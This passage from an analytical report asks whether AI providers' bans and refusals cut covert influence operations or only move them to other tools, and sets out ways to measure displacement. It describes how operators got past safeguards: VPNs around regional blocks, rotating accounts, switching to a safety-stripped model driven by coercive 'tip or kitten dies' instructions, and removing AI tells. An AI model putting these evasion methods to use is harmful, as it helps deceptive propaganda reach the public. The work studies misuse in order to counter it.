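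In both cases, Anthropic could see the refusal and the operator's next request, so there is strong evidence that one led to the other. The refusals hardly reduced the amount of propaganda, but the one in the Central African Republic may have prevented serious harm, which a count of posts would not show. An accusation that names no one is still dangerous, but less so than a list of names.

The two operations also reached very different audiences. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale. It put the radio operation in Category 4 because the station broadcast its material every day and other local news outlets carried it.

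### Operators who came back

When Stop News came back to ChatGPT, it made far fewer images. The original operation had made unusually many, mostly eye-catching cartoons to accompany articles and tweets.

This drop seems to have happened because the operators cut back on images in general, not because they were getting their cartoons from another company. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports.

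By January 2025, the banned operators' TikTok channel had an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia. ChatGPT wrote some of the scripts, but the newsreader came from a service that OpenAI could not identify. OpenAI's ban may have pushed the operators toward other companies' tools, or they may have chosen video because short videos were popular. Meta had also removed their Facebook and Instagram accounts, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of OpenAI's ban.

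Stop News may have gained viewers after its return. In 2024, most of its accounts on X had fewer than 100 followers, and its accounts on Facebook and Instagram had 2,100 in total. A year later, its main account on X still had only 172 followers, but 50 videos on one YouTube channel had about 255,000 views. OpenAI found no sign that people had shared those videos or that the media had cited them.

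OpenAI still lowered the operation's rating from Category 3 to Category 2. The original rating relied heavily on apparent partnerships with British organizations, including a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire. VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add text to the organizations' websites. The lower rating therefore corrects a mistake about 2024 and is not evidence that the ban reduced the operation's reach.

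Small operators can be persistent too. Anthropic found one person in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator's software requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Anthropic found similar videos on several channels but no evidence of a wider audience.

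The operator rotated accounts partly to get around usage limits, so the use of 29 accounts doesn't mean that Anthropic had already banned 28. But the case weakens the idea that domestic partisans with few resources will give up when they meet an obstacle. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built tools to detect the same pattern of behavior.

Sometimes a campaign returns without clear evidence that the same people are running it. OpenAI banned accounts whose material resembled that of two Iranian operations it had disrupted earlier, IUVM and Storm-2035. Some of the accounts produced propaganda only occasionally and more often asked for help designing English and Spanish lessons. They could have belonged to the original operators or to freelancers the same client had hired.

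Operators who return to one provider may also turn up at another. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to investigate suspicious activity in Kenya. Anthropic found someone requesting political tweets in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. The tweets praised a minister for stopping an electricity price increase and claimed that the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic put the operation in Category 1. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether this was someone OpenAI had banned.

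### Changing models without a known ban

In June 2024, a network of at least 686 accounts on X switched from an OpenAI model to Dolphin, a model whose safety features had been modified. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified the models from mistakes in the posts. In a May reply to Senator Sherrod Brown, one account introduced itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. Later posts were signed "Dolphin" or included notes about the model's instructions.

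Some of those notes matched a set of instructions written by Dolphin's creator. The instructions tell the model that it and its mother will receive a $2,000 tip each time it obeys, and that a kitten will die each time it refuses. They did not always work, and at least one account posted an apology for being unable to write the requested tweet.

The accounts posed as conservative Americans and only replied to other people's posts. Their output was fairly low until mid-June, then rose sharply. On several days after that, they posted more than 1,000 replies supporting Donald Trump or attacking the Democrats. A less restricted model might have made the increase possible, but the presidential debate in late June explains it at least as well. A network built to influence the election had good reason to post more as the campaign intensified.

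There is also no evidence that OpenAI had refused or banned the operators. The reply to Senator Brown was a polite greeting, not a refusal. The network had made over 1,200 posts about Ohio's Republican Senate primary, which took place in March, well before the switch, so OpenAI's restrictions had evidently not hindered the operators much. They may have changed models to save money, or because they expected trouble.

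The network drew little engagement after the switch. By mid-September, its more than 130,000 posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. However, a typical post had several dozen views because it appeared under someone else's popular post. At 30 views each, the posts would have collected almost 4 million views, although many could have come from the same people.

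The Russian network CopyCop ran its models on its own servers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 new CopyCop websites in 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. The report concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the websites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers. The models appear to be one or two modified versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

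No refusal or ban is documented here either, but Dougan has given a reason for avoiding Western models. At a January 2025 meeting in Moscow, he complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news and said new ones had to be trained "from the Russian perspective". He also asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in training. His complaint was about political bias, which a model can pick up from its training data even if the provider has no usage restrictions. Refusals may have added to his frustration, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

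CopyCop's models left obvious mistakes in its articles. One article included a statement that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023, and another ended with a note describing its tone as "objective and factual". Its websites also contained model output requesting more context about what to rewrite.

Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's safeguards also makes it worse at following instructions. That may partly explain the errors, but the X network had left a similar mistake in a post while it was still using an OpenAI model. A person who read the articles before publication would have caught these errors, whichever model made them.

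CopyCop reaches people mainly through its fake interviews and forged documents. Recorded Future reports that these regularly attract many real users after pro-Russian influencers share them. The news articles that its open-weight model rewrote mostly serve to make the websites look genuine. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or received any mention on social media. A better model might therefore not have increased the network's reach very much.

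Some operators use several providers from the start, so losing access to one may hardly slow them down. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) is based on invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to both services, each costing a little over €20 a month. The investigators traced the invoices to Artur Tevosyan, who coordinates the Russian influence organization Politology in the Central African Republic. One of the ChatGPT invoices was in the name of a former French embassy employee whom media linked to Politology had smeared.

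OpenAI linked the invoices to a group of accounts, which it suspended. The accounts had mainly been used to translate and summarize press coverage, tasks that All Eyes on Wagner considers too ordinary to trigger safeguards. Anthropic's investigation of the radio operation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner and led to an operator with the same role in the same organization as Tevosyan, so it was probably him too. If only one company had acted, the operator could have continued with the other's model the same day.

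Another pro-Russian operator combined models, although neither is known to have refused a request. In an operation aimed at African audiences, the user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter an image that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI treats this as experimentation. Such cases show that using a second model is normal for these operators, so it is risky to count every change of model as displacement.

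### Why use ChatGPT from China?

The people behind the 2026 campaign against American data centers used ChatGPT, even though OpenAI does not offer it in China and good Chinese models are free to download. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes them as probably part of a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. Their use of ChatGPT suggests that restrictions do not reliably push operators toward open-weight models, since Chinese operators should have been among the first to switch.

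The team got around the regional block with VPNs, which hide a user's location. This probably took almost no extra effort, because China also blocks X and Facebook, and the team needed a way to reach those sites to do its job. The block would have been a bigger obstacle for someone with no other reason to use a VPN.

ChatGPT also did most of what the team wanted. It refused to write inflammatory personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but it produced comic strips and comments about data centers raising household electricity bills. This material resembled what many real Americans say. The posts linked to genuine news stories, and most received little or no visible engagement.

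OpenAI could not determine why the team preferred an American model. ChatGPT may have written more natural English, or the team may not have bothered to set up an alternative. An operator has little reason to make even a small effort to switch while its current provider still answers most requests. The case therefore shows that operators don't automatically move to open-weight models, but it is weak evidence of what this team would do if OpenAI managed to shut it out completely.

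At the same time, OpenAI banned a second group of users in China who also reached ChatGPT through VPNs. Their prompts contained terms typical of China's public security system, whose officers are supposed to have local Chinese models available. The group used ChatGPT to write comments and make political cartoons about American tariffs.

Regional blocks were no more effective against Iranian propaganda institutions. In 2026, Anthropic banned three accounts linked to such institutions. The users had got around the block by registering with foreign phone numbers and connecting through VPNs, but they told Claude where they were and whom they worked for, which helped Anthropic identify them.

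Operators also seem content with less powerful models. The influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, even for supplying a radio station and running large networks of fake accounts. None used the more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

### The chatbot that shut down

The clearest example of someone stopping after a ban comes from an open political campaign. In January 2024, the AI company Delphi built a chatbot for a political group supporting Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman who was running against President Biden for the party's nomination. The chatbot answered voters' questions in Phillips's style and told users that it was an AI.

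The Washington Post reported that OpenAI suspended Delphi's account shortly before the New Hampshire primary. OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. Delphi then took the chatbot down. The group had already asked Delphi to switch to open-source technology, so it evidently saw another model as a realistic option. There is no known relaunch. Phillips lost the primary a few days later and left the race in March, so there was little time or reason to rebuild the chatbot.

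The ban clearly caused the shutdown, but the case is a poor example of restrictions reducing political misuse, because the chatbot was labeled and was built to promote a real candidate. Delphi was also an identifiable company with other customers and a reputation to protect, whereas a covert operator can return under an invented name. A similar project might now move to Claude, since Anthropic's current rules allow labeled campaign chatbots.

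### The responses side by side

The table compares the seven best-known cases. "No sign" means that the published evidence doesn't mention the response, which doesn't rule it out.

| Case | Gave up | Did less or worse work | Came back or got around a block | Used another model | Worked without AI | Evidence that a restriction caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2Z | No | Silent for nearly three months | No sign | Yes | Possibly | Fairly strong for the silence, weaker for the later use of Claude |
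| Takaichi campaign | No | Possibly | Same user returned with a report | Claimed | Possibly | Strong that the refusal failed, weak on what replaced ChatGPT |
| Stop News | No | Far fewer images | Yes | Yes, for video | No sign | Moderate |
| 686 accounts on X | No | No | No sign | Yes | No sign | None |
| CopyCop | No | Possibly more errors | No sign | Yes | No sign | None |
| Data center campaign | No | No sign | Yes, with VPNs | No sign | No sign | Weak, because the team needed VPNs anyway |
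| Phillips chatbot | Yes | No | No sign | Requested, but no sign of a relaunch | No sign | Strong |

Changing models is the most common response in the table, but no known refusal or ban preceded the change in its two best-documented cases, CopyCop and the X network. A2Z is the only case in which a known ban came before a known change of provider, and the operator might have used both companies' models all along.

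None of the seven operators clearly went back to working entirely without AI. The International Burke Institute, which is not in the table, may come closest, since its largely copied website kept growing after the ban.

### Operators who leave no trace

The table does not show what share of all operators carry on after a restriction, although six of its seven did. Investigators find operators through their activity, and an operator who gives up leaves no further activity to find. Even if a provider learned that an operator had given up, it would probably not publish the case, because there would be little of interest to report.

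The invented figures below show how much this can distort the evidence. Suppose providers refuse or ban 100 operators. Investigators find half of those who come back, because their habits are already known, a fifth of those who move to another provider, and a tenth of those who move to a private model. In the first scenario, 40 operators give up. In the second, only 10 do, and the other 30 move to private models.

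| | Gave up | Came back | Moved to another provider | Moved to a private model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario: operators | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| First scenario: cases found | 0 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Second scenario: operators | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Second scenario: cases found | 0 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 23 |

Restrictions stop four times as many operators in the first scenario, but the published cases would look almost the same. In both, most of the known operators would have come back, and none would appear to have given up. The only difference would be three extra cases of private models, which could easily be due to chance. Published cases can therefore make restrictions look less effective than they are, because they leave out operators who stopped, and can also hide displacement, because they leave out most of those who moved to private models.

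The known users of open-weight models all revealed themselves. The X network posted its model's name and instructions. CopyCop published its model's confused replies, and Dougan appeared on French television with a computer script that showed he was running models himself. The Chinese police project was discovered because someone asked ChatGPT to improve a report about it. An operator who checked every post and didn't disclose the equipment would probably not appear in any of these reports.

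Finding operators who move to another provider also depends on luck and cooperation. OpenAI connected A2Z to the later operation because Anthropic had published detailed findings. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI, and both companies learned about Politology's subscriptions from outside investigators. Most known cases therefore come from companies that investigate misuse and share what they learn. A provider that does neither could host many displaced operators without anyone noticing.

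The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found and are not typical. Selecting cases this way favors large or unusual operations over the lone user who wanted one fake picture. If small operators are the most likely to give up, the published cases underrepresent the people restrictions may work best on.

Even the low reach of most known operations is hard to interpret, because Anthropic often sees an operation while its operators are still building it. For example, it banned a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites but had not yet built an audience. The sites might have failed anyway, like many others, or the ban might have stopped them before they gained readers.

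Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations but not what any of the operators did after losing their accounts. Most published evidence ends when a restriction would begin to have an effect. A2Z and Stop News are unusually informative because OpenAI kept looking for them afterward.

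## How to measure whether misuse fell or moved

Providers mostly publish figures on their own enforcement: how many accounts they banned, what share of harmful requests their models refused, and how many operations they exposed. Each figure can rise or fall whether misuse shrinks or moves elsewhere.

| Figure | If misuse falls | If misuse moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | Falls if operators give up; rises if it took a large round of bans to make them give up | Falls if operators leave; rises if they open several new accounts before leaving |
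| Share of harmful requests refused | Falls if the operators with the crudest requests stop; rises if a stricter model puts people off | Falls if operators take those requests to another model; rises if they keep testing the old one |
| Operations reported | Falls if there are fewer to find; rises if the provider hires more investigators | Falls if operators move out of sight; rises if a second provider reports the same operators |

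Banned accounts are also a poor unit for measuring misuse. The person in Bangladesh who produced fake news with Claude used 29 accounts, so banning that one person adds 29 to a provider's total. The Takaichi campaign came to light through a single ChatGPT account, so banning its user adds only one, even though the user described a program that OpenAI estimated had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts.

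Refusal rates miss misuse that relies on requests a model has no reason to refuse. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a meaningful share of the activity it investigated fell in a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. An operation that uses ChatGPT only for such tasks could double in size without any refusals. Retries can also inflate refusal counts, since an operator who rewords a request until it works on the tenth try produces nine refusals but only one post.

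Investigators also have to decide where one operation ends and another begins. The Takaichi user's activity led OpenAI to a website it had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Investigators could count the Takaichi campaign as a new operation or as a continuation of Spamouflage. Stop News appears in OpenAI's reports for both 2024 and 2025, so anyone who simply tallied reports would count it twice.

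### The weighted displacement quotient

Police evaluators have a similar problem when burglars move from a protected neighborhood to the next one. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed the weighted displacement quotient to measure this in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). It compares the change in crime nearby with the change in the target area, after adjusting both for the general trend.

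For AI, the calculation needs three series of counts:

- A: operations that use the restricted providers' models
- B: operations that use the alternatives, such as other providers and open-weight models
- C: a comparison series that the restriction does not affect, which indicates how much misuse would have changed anyway

Quotient = (B/C after − B/C before) / (A/C after − A/C before)

The quotient is meaningful only if A/C has fallen. Bowers and Johnson set this condition because a restriction can't have displaced misuse that it didn't reduce. If A/C has fallen, the table, adapted from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, shows how to interpret the quotient.

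| Quotient | What happened at the alternatives, relative to the trend |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Misuse fell by more than at the restricted providers |
| Between 0 and 1 | Misuse fell too, but by less |
| 0 | No change |
| Between 0 and −1 | Misuse rose, offsetting part of the fall |
| −1 | Misuse rose by exactly as much as it fell at the restricted providers |
| Below −1 | Misuse rose by more than it fell, so the total is higher than expected |

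Here is an invented example. Investigators count operations in the year before and the year after a group of providers tightens its restrictions.

| | Before | After | Expected after, from the trend in C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 44 | −24 |
| B | 10 | 22 | 11 | +11 |
| C | 100 | 110 | | |

A/C fell from 0.40 to about 0.18, and B/C rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Dividing the change in B/C (0.10) by the change in A/C (−0.218) gives a quotient of about −0.46, so nearly half of the fall reappeared at the alternatives. The last column gives the same answer, since 11 is 46 percent of 24. The difference is 13 fewer operations than expected, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* calls the total net effect.

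Numbers this small also vary by chance. If the operations are independent events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 38 fewer operations to 12 more, so the example is compatible with no reduction. If every count were four times as large, the interval would run from about 102 fewer to 2 fewer, which would just rule out zero. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about 12 a year, so no single company's published cases come close to being enough.

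The quotient is least reliable when the restriction has had little effect. If A had fallen from an expected 44 to 43 while B still rose by 11, the quotient would be −11. That suggests severe displacement, but one fewer operation in A would halve the figure to −5.5, and one more would leave it undefined. Researchers should always publish the counts along with the quotient.

### Correcting for operations that investigators miss

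The example so far counts detected operations as if there were no others. This doesn't distort the quotient if investigators find the same share of A and B, but they probably don't, because a provider can read what its own users type, while nobody can read the prompts on a private computer.

Suppose investigators detect 80 percent of the operations in A but only 40 percent of those in B. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the corrected figures.

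| | Before | After | Expected after, from the trend in C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 55 | −30 |
| B | 25 | 55 | 27.5 | +27.5 |
| Total | 75 | 80 | 82.5 | −2.5 |

The quotient is now about −0.92, so a rise elsewhere offset almost the whole fall. The restriction prevented only two or three operations, compared with 13 in the uncorrected figures.

Detection rates can also change during a study. After a large round of bans, investigators may look harder at open-weight models because they expect operators to move there. If they found 40 percent of the operations in B before the restriction and 55 percent afterward, B would have grown from 25 to 40 instead of 55. The quotient would be −0.42, and the restriction would have prevented about 17 operations. This estimate depends heavily on detection rates that nobody currently knows.

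### Weighting by reach

Operations also differ greatly in how many people see them. Suppose each operation in A averages 10,000 views and each one in B averages 6,000. After adjusting for the detection rates of 80 and 40 percent, total views fall from 650,000 before the restriction to 580,000 after it. That is 19 percent below the 715,000 researchers would have expected if views had risen by 10 percent, as in C. The same data therefore show nearly complete displacement when researchers count operations, but a modest reduction in misuse when they count views.

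The gain depends on operators losing viewers when they change models. There is little reason to expect this, because they can keep posting from the same accounts to the same followers. If the operators who moved from A to B each kept their 10,000 views, the total would be 690,000, only 3.5 percent below the expected figure. Researchers should measure the reach of the same operators before and after they move, rather than apply an average for all users of each kind of model.

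Reach also misses some harms, such as the fear caused by the website that exposed dissidents' personal information. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) adapts a related crime statistic to give more weight to more harmful crimes. Analysts could do the same for influence operations, but they would have to decide how many views of a dull post do as much harm as one forged document. Publishing results with several sets of weights would let readers see how much the conclusion depends on that decision.

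### Finding a comparison that stays unaffected

C is the hardest of the three series to find. It should rise and fall with the general level of political manipulation, but the restriction must not affect it.

Using operations without AI as C can hide displacement, because some operators may respond to a ban by going back to human writers, which would add them to C. Suppose 11 operators in the first example did this, so that C rose to 121 instead of 110. The quotient would then be about −0.35, which would suggest that only a third of the fall reappeared elsewhere. But 22 of the 24 operations that disappeared from A would have moved, 11 to other models and 11 to human writers.

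The opposite error is also possible. If bans made operators wary of influence work in general, C would fall, and the calculation would count part of the restriction's success as an ordinary decline. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Be alert to unexpected benefits* warns police about this and recommends comparison areas that resemble the target area but are far from it.

Distance is hard to define for AI. Researchers could use romance scams run on the same providers' models as a comparison, because the scams benefit from many of the same improvements in AI, but a provider's new detection tools may catch scammers as well. If a restriction covers only some countries, operations aimed at other countries may be a better comparison, as long as operators don't change targets. Since no comparison is ideal, researchers should use several and check whether the results agree.

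The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises police to choose a displacement area (B) where offenders could plausibly go and to keep it in proportion to the target area. Eleven extra operations are obvious when there were ten before, but would be too few to notice in a count of all political posts on Telegram.

### Following operators after a ban

Research firms such as Graphika, government agencies such as VIGINUM, and university teams often find operations on social media without seeing a provider's records. They could note which model each operation used and track how the shares change, but a rise in the share using alternatives would not by itself show that misuse moved. Suppose 60 of 100 known operations use a restricted model and 40 use an alternative. If 30 of the 60 stop and none switch, the alternatives' share still rises from 40 to 57 percent.

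Investigators often can't tell which model an operator used, either. OpenAI could not confirm which services made the videos for Stop News, even after reading the prompts the operators had prepared for those services. Other operations are hard to classify. Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, so counting it as an AI operation would exaggerate how much it could lose from a ban.

The time between a ban and an operation's return can show whether the ban really interrupted it. Providers know when they closed the accounts, and social media platforms know when the operators posted. A2Z was silent for almost three months. The provider's dates alone are not enough. OpenAI's reports on Stop News are a year apart, but the operators' TikTok channel was already publishing AI-made news videos three months after the first report.

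An average return time can also be wrong because it leaves out operators whom investigators haven't found again. Suppose ten operators lose their accounts and investigators find four of them active again after an average of 60 days. The other six may have stopped, or they may be working unnoticed. It would be more accurate to report that investigators found four of the ten active again within six months. Even a long silence may be due to the end of a contract or an election rather than the loss of an account.

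Researchers could also measure how much an operator pays for each view by a real person. An operation that spends $50,000 a month and gets 500,000 real views pays 10 cents per view. If a ban raises its spending to $55,000 and cuts its real views to 250,000, it pays 22 cents per view. The ban hasn't stopped the operation, but it has more than doubled the cost of each real view.

Platforms hold the view counts and are best placed to separate real viewers from bots. Operators hold the records of their costs, which outsiders see only through leaks or when someone pastes a budget into a chatbot. A few popular posts can also distort the average. According to OpenAI, views of the Stop News videos with an AI newsreader ranged from 87 to 63,300. If one video that popular appeared before a ban and none appeared after it, the ban could look very effective, so researchers should report the median as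 well.

### Looking for traces in the content

Watermarks can help show which images came from which provider. Suppose a platform identifies a network of fake accounts that posts 1,000 images a month, 600 of them with OpenAI's mark. After a rule change, only 100 images a month carry the mark. If the total falls to about 500, the operators are probably making fewer images. If it stays near 1,000, they have probably replaced OpenAI's tool.

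The second result could also mean that the operators kept using ChatGPT but started removing the marks. OpenAI added SynthID watermarks only in 2026, so a rise in marked images that year could come from the new marks rather than more misuse. OpenAI's public checking tool detects SynthID marks that originate from OpenAI and shows any C2PA record it finds. To follow an operator from one generator to another, platforms would also need a way to recognize other companies' watermarks.

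For text, the best evidence comes from comparing posts with a provider's records. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI found that comments ChatGPT had written exactly matched posts on X and Telegram. The same accounts also appeared to post material from other sources. If a provider measured each month what share of an account's posts matched its records, it could see whether the account had stopped posting or had only stopped using the provider's model.

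Small edits can defeat exact matching. A caption on one Stop News video contained a French grammar mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation, apparently because someone had transcribed the caption from the audio. Providers can search for near matches, but common political slogans will then produce false alarms. Providers also have to delete old conversations at some point, which limits how far back they can search.

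Outsiders have to rely on weaker clues, such as refusal messages posted by accident or phrases a model overuses. Operators learn to hide these. In October 2025, OpenAI described a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes or removed them by hand, after months of public discussion of them as a sign of AI writing. Fewer posts with such clues could mean less AI writing, a different model or better editing.

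### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and it could also work for influence operations:

Estimated total = (operations on list 1 × operations on list 2) / operations on both lists

Suppose a provider's investigators find 30 operations and outside researchers find 20, with 10 on both lists. The provider found 10 of the outsiders' 20 operations, which suggests that it finds about half of all operations. Its 30 would then be half of an estimated total of 60. The two groups found 40 different operations between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered. Detection rates estimated this way could replace the invented rates of 80 and 40 percent in the earlier example.

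The method assumes that each group finds operations independently, but the groups exchange tips. If tips raised the overlap from 10 to 15, the estimate would fall to 40 and only five operations would seem to be missing from both lists. Each group's list should therefore include only what it found before hearing from the other. Different names for the same operation cause the opposite error. If the researchers missed two of the ten matches, the estimate would rise to 75.

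Operations that run on private models can't appear in a provider's records, but the estimate can still be right if outside researchers are as likely to find them as any others. Researchers are probably less likely to find them, because they often start from cases that providers have published. Suppose there are 40 operations on a provider's models and 40 on private ones. The provider finds 20 of the operations on its models. Outside researchers find 20 of those 40 but only 10 of the private ones, and 10 operations are on both lists. The estimate is 60 operations, although there are actually 80.

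Download counts might show whether people turn to safety-modified models after a provider tightens its rules, but the public data are poor. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that Hugging Face shows only the downloads for the past month and for all time, counted by repository and not by user. To study a rule change, a researcher has to start recording the figures before it happens. Some downloads don't appear in the counts, and people can get models from other sites, such as GitHub, Civitai and ModelScope.

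Researchers could learn little about influence operations from even perfect download records. An operator needs only one copy, so thirty operators switching on the same day would make no visible difference among tens of millions of downloads. Others may have downloaded a model months earlier in case they lost access to ChatGPT. A large rise in downloads after a rule change would suggest that many ordinary users had moved, provided no popular new model came out at the same time. Operators could have moved even if downloads did not rise.

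### Three study designs

When a provider changes its rules, researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare misuse before and after the change. By October 20, 2026, for example, OpenAI had begun producing cartoons when users requested pictures of election interference. Researchers could count realistic AI-made pictures of election fraud on social media before and after this change, then compare the difference with that for realistic fake pictures of a subject the new rule does not cover, such as a war.

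This change would be hard to study because it came roughly two weeks before the US midterm elections. Demand for pictures of election fraud was probably rising anyway, and there was no reason to expect demand for fake war pictures to follow the same trend. A change several months before an election would be easier to study.

Relaxing a rule can be as informative as imposing one. Anthropic ended its blanket ban on campaign material in September 2025. If honest campaign emails written with Claude increased afterward and those written with other models fell by the same amount, the old ban had mostly sent lawful campaigns elsewhere.

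Providers could use the same method to study individual operators, comparing those already banned with those banned later, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with influencers. The outcome should be everything an operator posts, whichever tool produced it, just as the influencer study measured attention outside the platforms that imposed the bans. If several providers ban an operator at almost the same time, researchers should count this as one event, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with bans that came within 11 days of each other.

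A provider could also introduce new enforcement in some countries before others. Suppose it can train only enough investigators to add four of 12 countries every three months. If it chooses the order by lottery, the countries still waiting make a good comparison group. Researchers should not compare countries that have just received the new enforcement with those that received it earlier, because its effects may still be growing in the earlier group.

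The rollout order should depend on the country whose politics an operation targets, not on where the user seems to be. Bot Mutiny reports that the Dark Clark operators used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on Russia, and that they were trying to influence Latin America. A provider shouldn't withhold available protection before an election just to create a comparison group. Choosing the order by lottery is easier to justify when the provider can't protect every country at once.

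The most direct test would be to check whether operators banned by one provider appear at another, which companies could do by comparing email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and website names. Some operators reuse these. In one hacking case, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages.

A banned operator found at another provider may have used both all along, so researchers would need to know when it opened the second account and how often similar operators open one without a ban. Suppose 20 of 100 banned operators open an account with another provider within three months, and 8 of 100 comparable operators do so before their own bans. The bans would then account for about 12 of the 20. The true number could be higher, because researchers would miss some operators that use new names or move to private models.

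The table shows what each design would find in the two cases.

| Design | Result that would indicate reduction | Result that would indicate displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences around a rule change | Misuse across all tools falls relative to the comparison group | Misuse with the restricted model falls, but misuse with other tools rises by a similar amount |
| Staggered enforcement across countries | Deceptive content aimed at a country falls once enforcement starts there, whatever tool produced it | The total aimed at that country doesn't fall, or it rises in countries still waiting |
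| Matching banned operators across providers | Few appear elsewhere beyond the usual rate, and their social media accounts stay quiet | Many open accounts elsewhere soon after a ban, or keep posting although no provider recognizes them |

A restriction will often both reduce misuse and move some of it elsewhere. For example, if misuse with the restricted model falls by 30 operations and misuse elsewhere rises by 12 as a result, total misuse has fallen by 18. Researchers should decide before they see the data how long to follow operators and how large a change would count as success. If they stop after a month, they may mistake a pause for a reduction, and if they continue for two years, they may attribute the effects of newer models to the restriction.

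### What companies would need to share

No single company has the data for these studies. AI providers know the prompts and the dates of bans, social media platforms know the posts and views, and Hugging Face knows more about downloads than it publishes. Useful research would require a common record for each operation, including:

- when investigators first found it and when each company acted
- whether they found it themselves or through a tip
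- which models and social media accounts the operators used, as far as anyone knows
- how many real people saw the content
- whether the operators were active again after 3, 6 and 12 months

Providers would also have to say how many investigators were looking for misuse and when their detection tools changed. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether misuse rose or providers just detected more of it.

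Sharing identifiers creates a privacy problem, particularly for people whom a provider has banned by mistake. Companies can turn each email address into a coded string and compare only the codes, but anyone with a list of likely addresses can code them the same way and look for matches. It would therefore be safer for an independent research body to hold the codes under strict access rules than for every company to be able to download them. That body could compare records after each company has finished its own investigations, so nobody would have to leave an operator's account open for the study. It should publish only totals, so that companies can't use the results as a shared blacklist.

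The body would also need records of operators who never reappeared, since threat reports rarely mention them. If a provider banned 50 operators and found only 10 of them again, researchers would need to know about the other 40 to look for them elsewhere.
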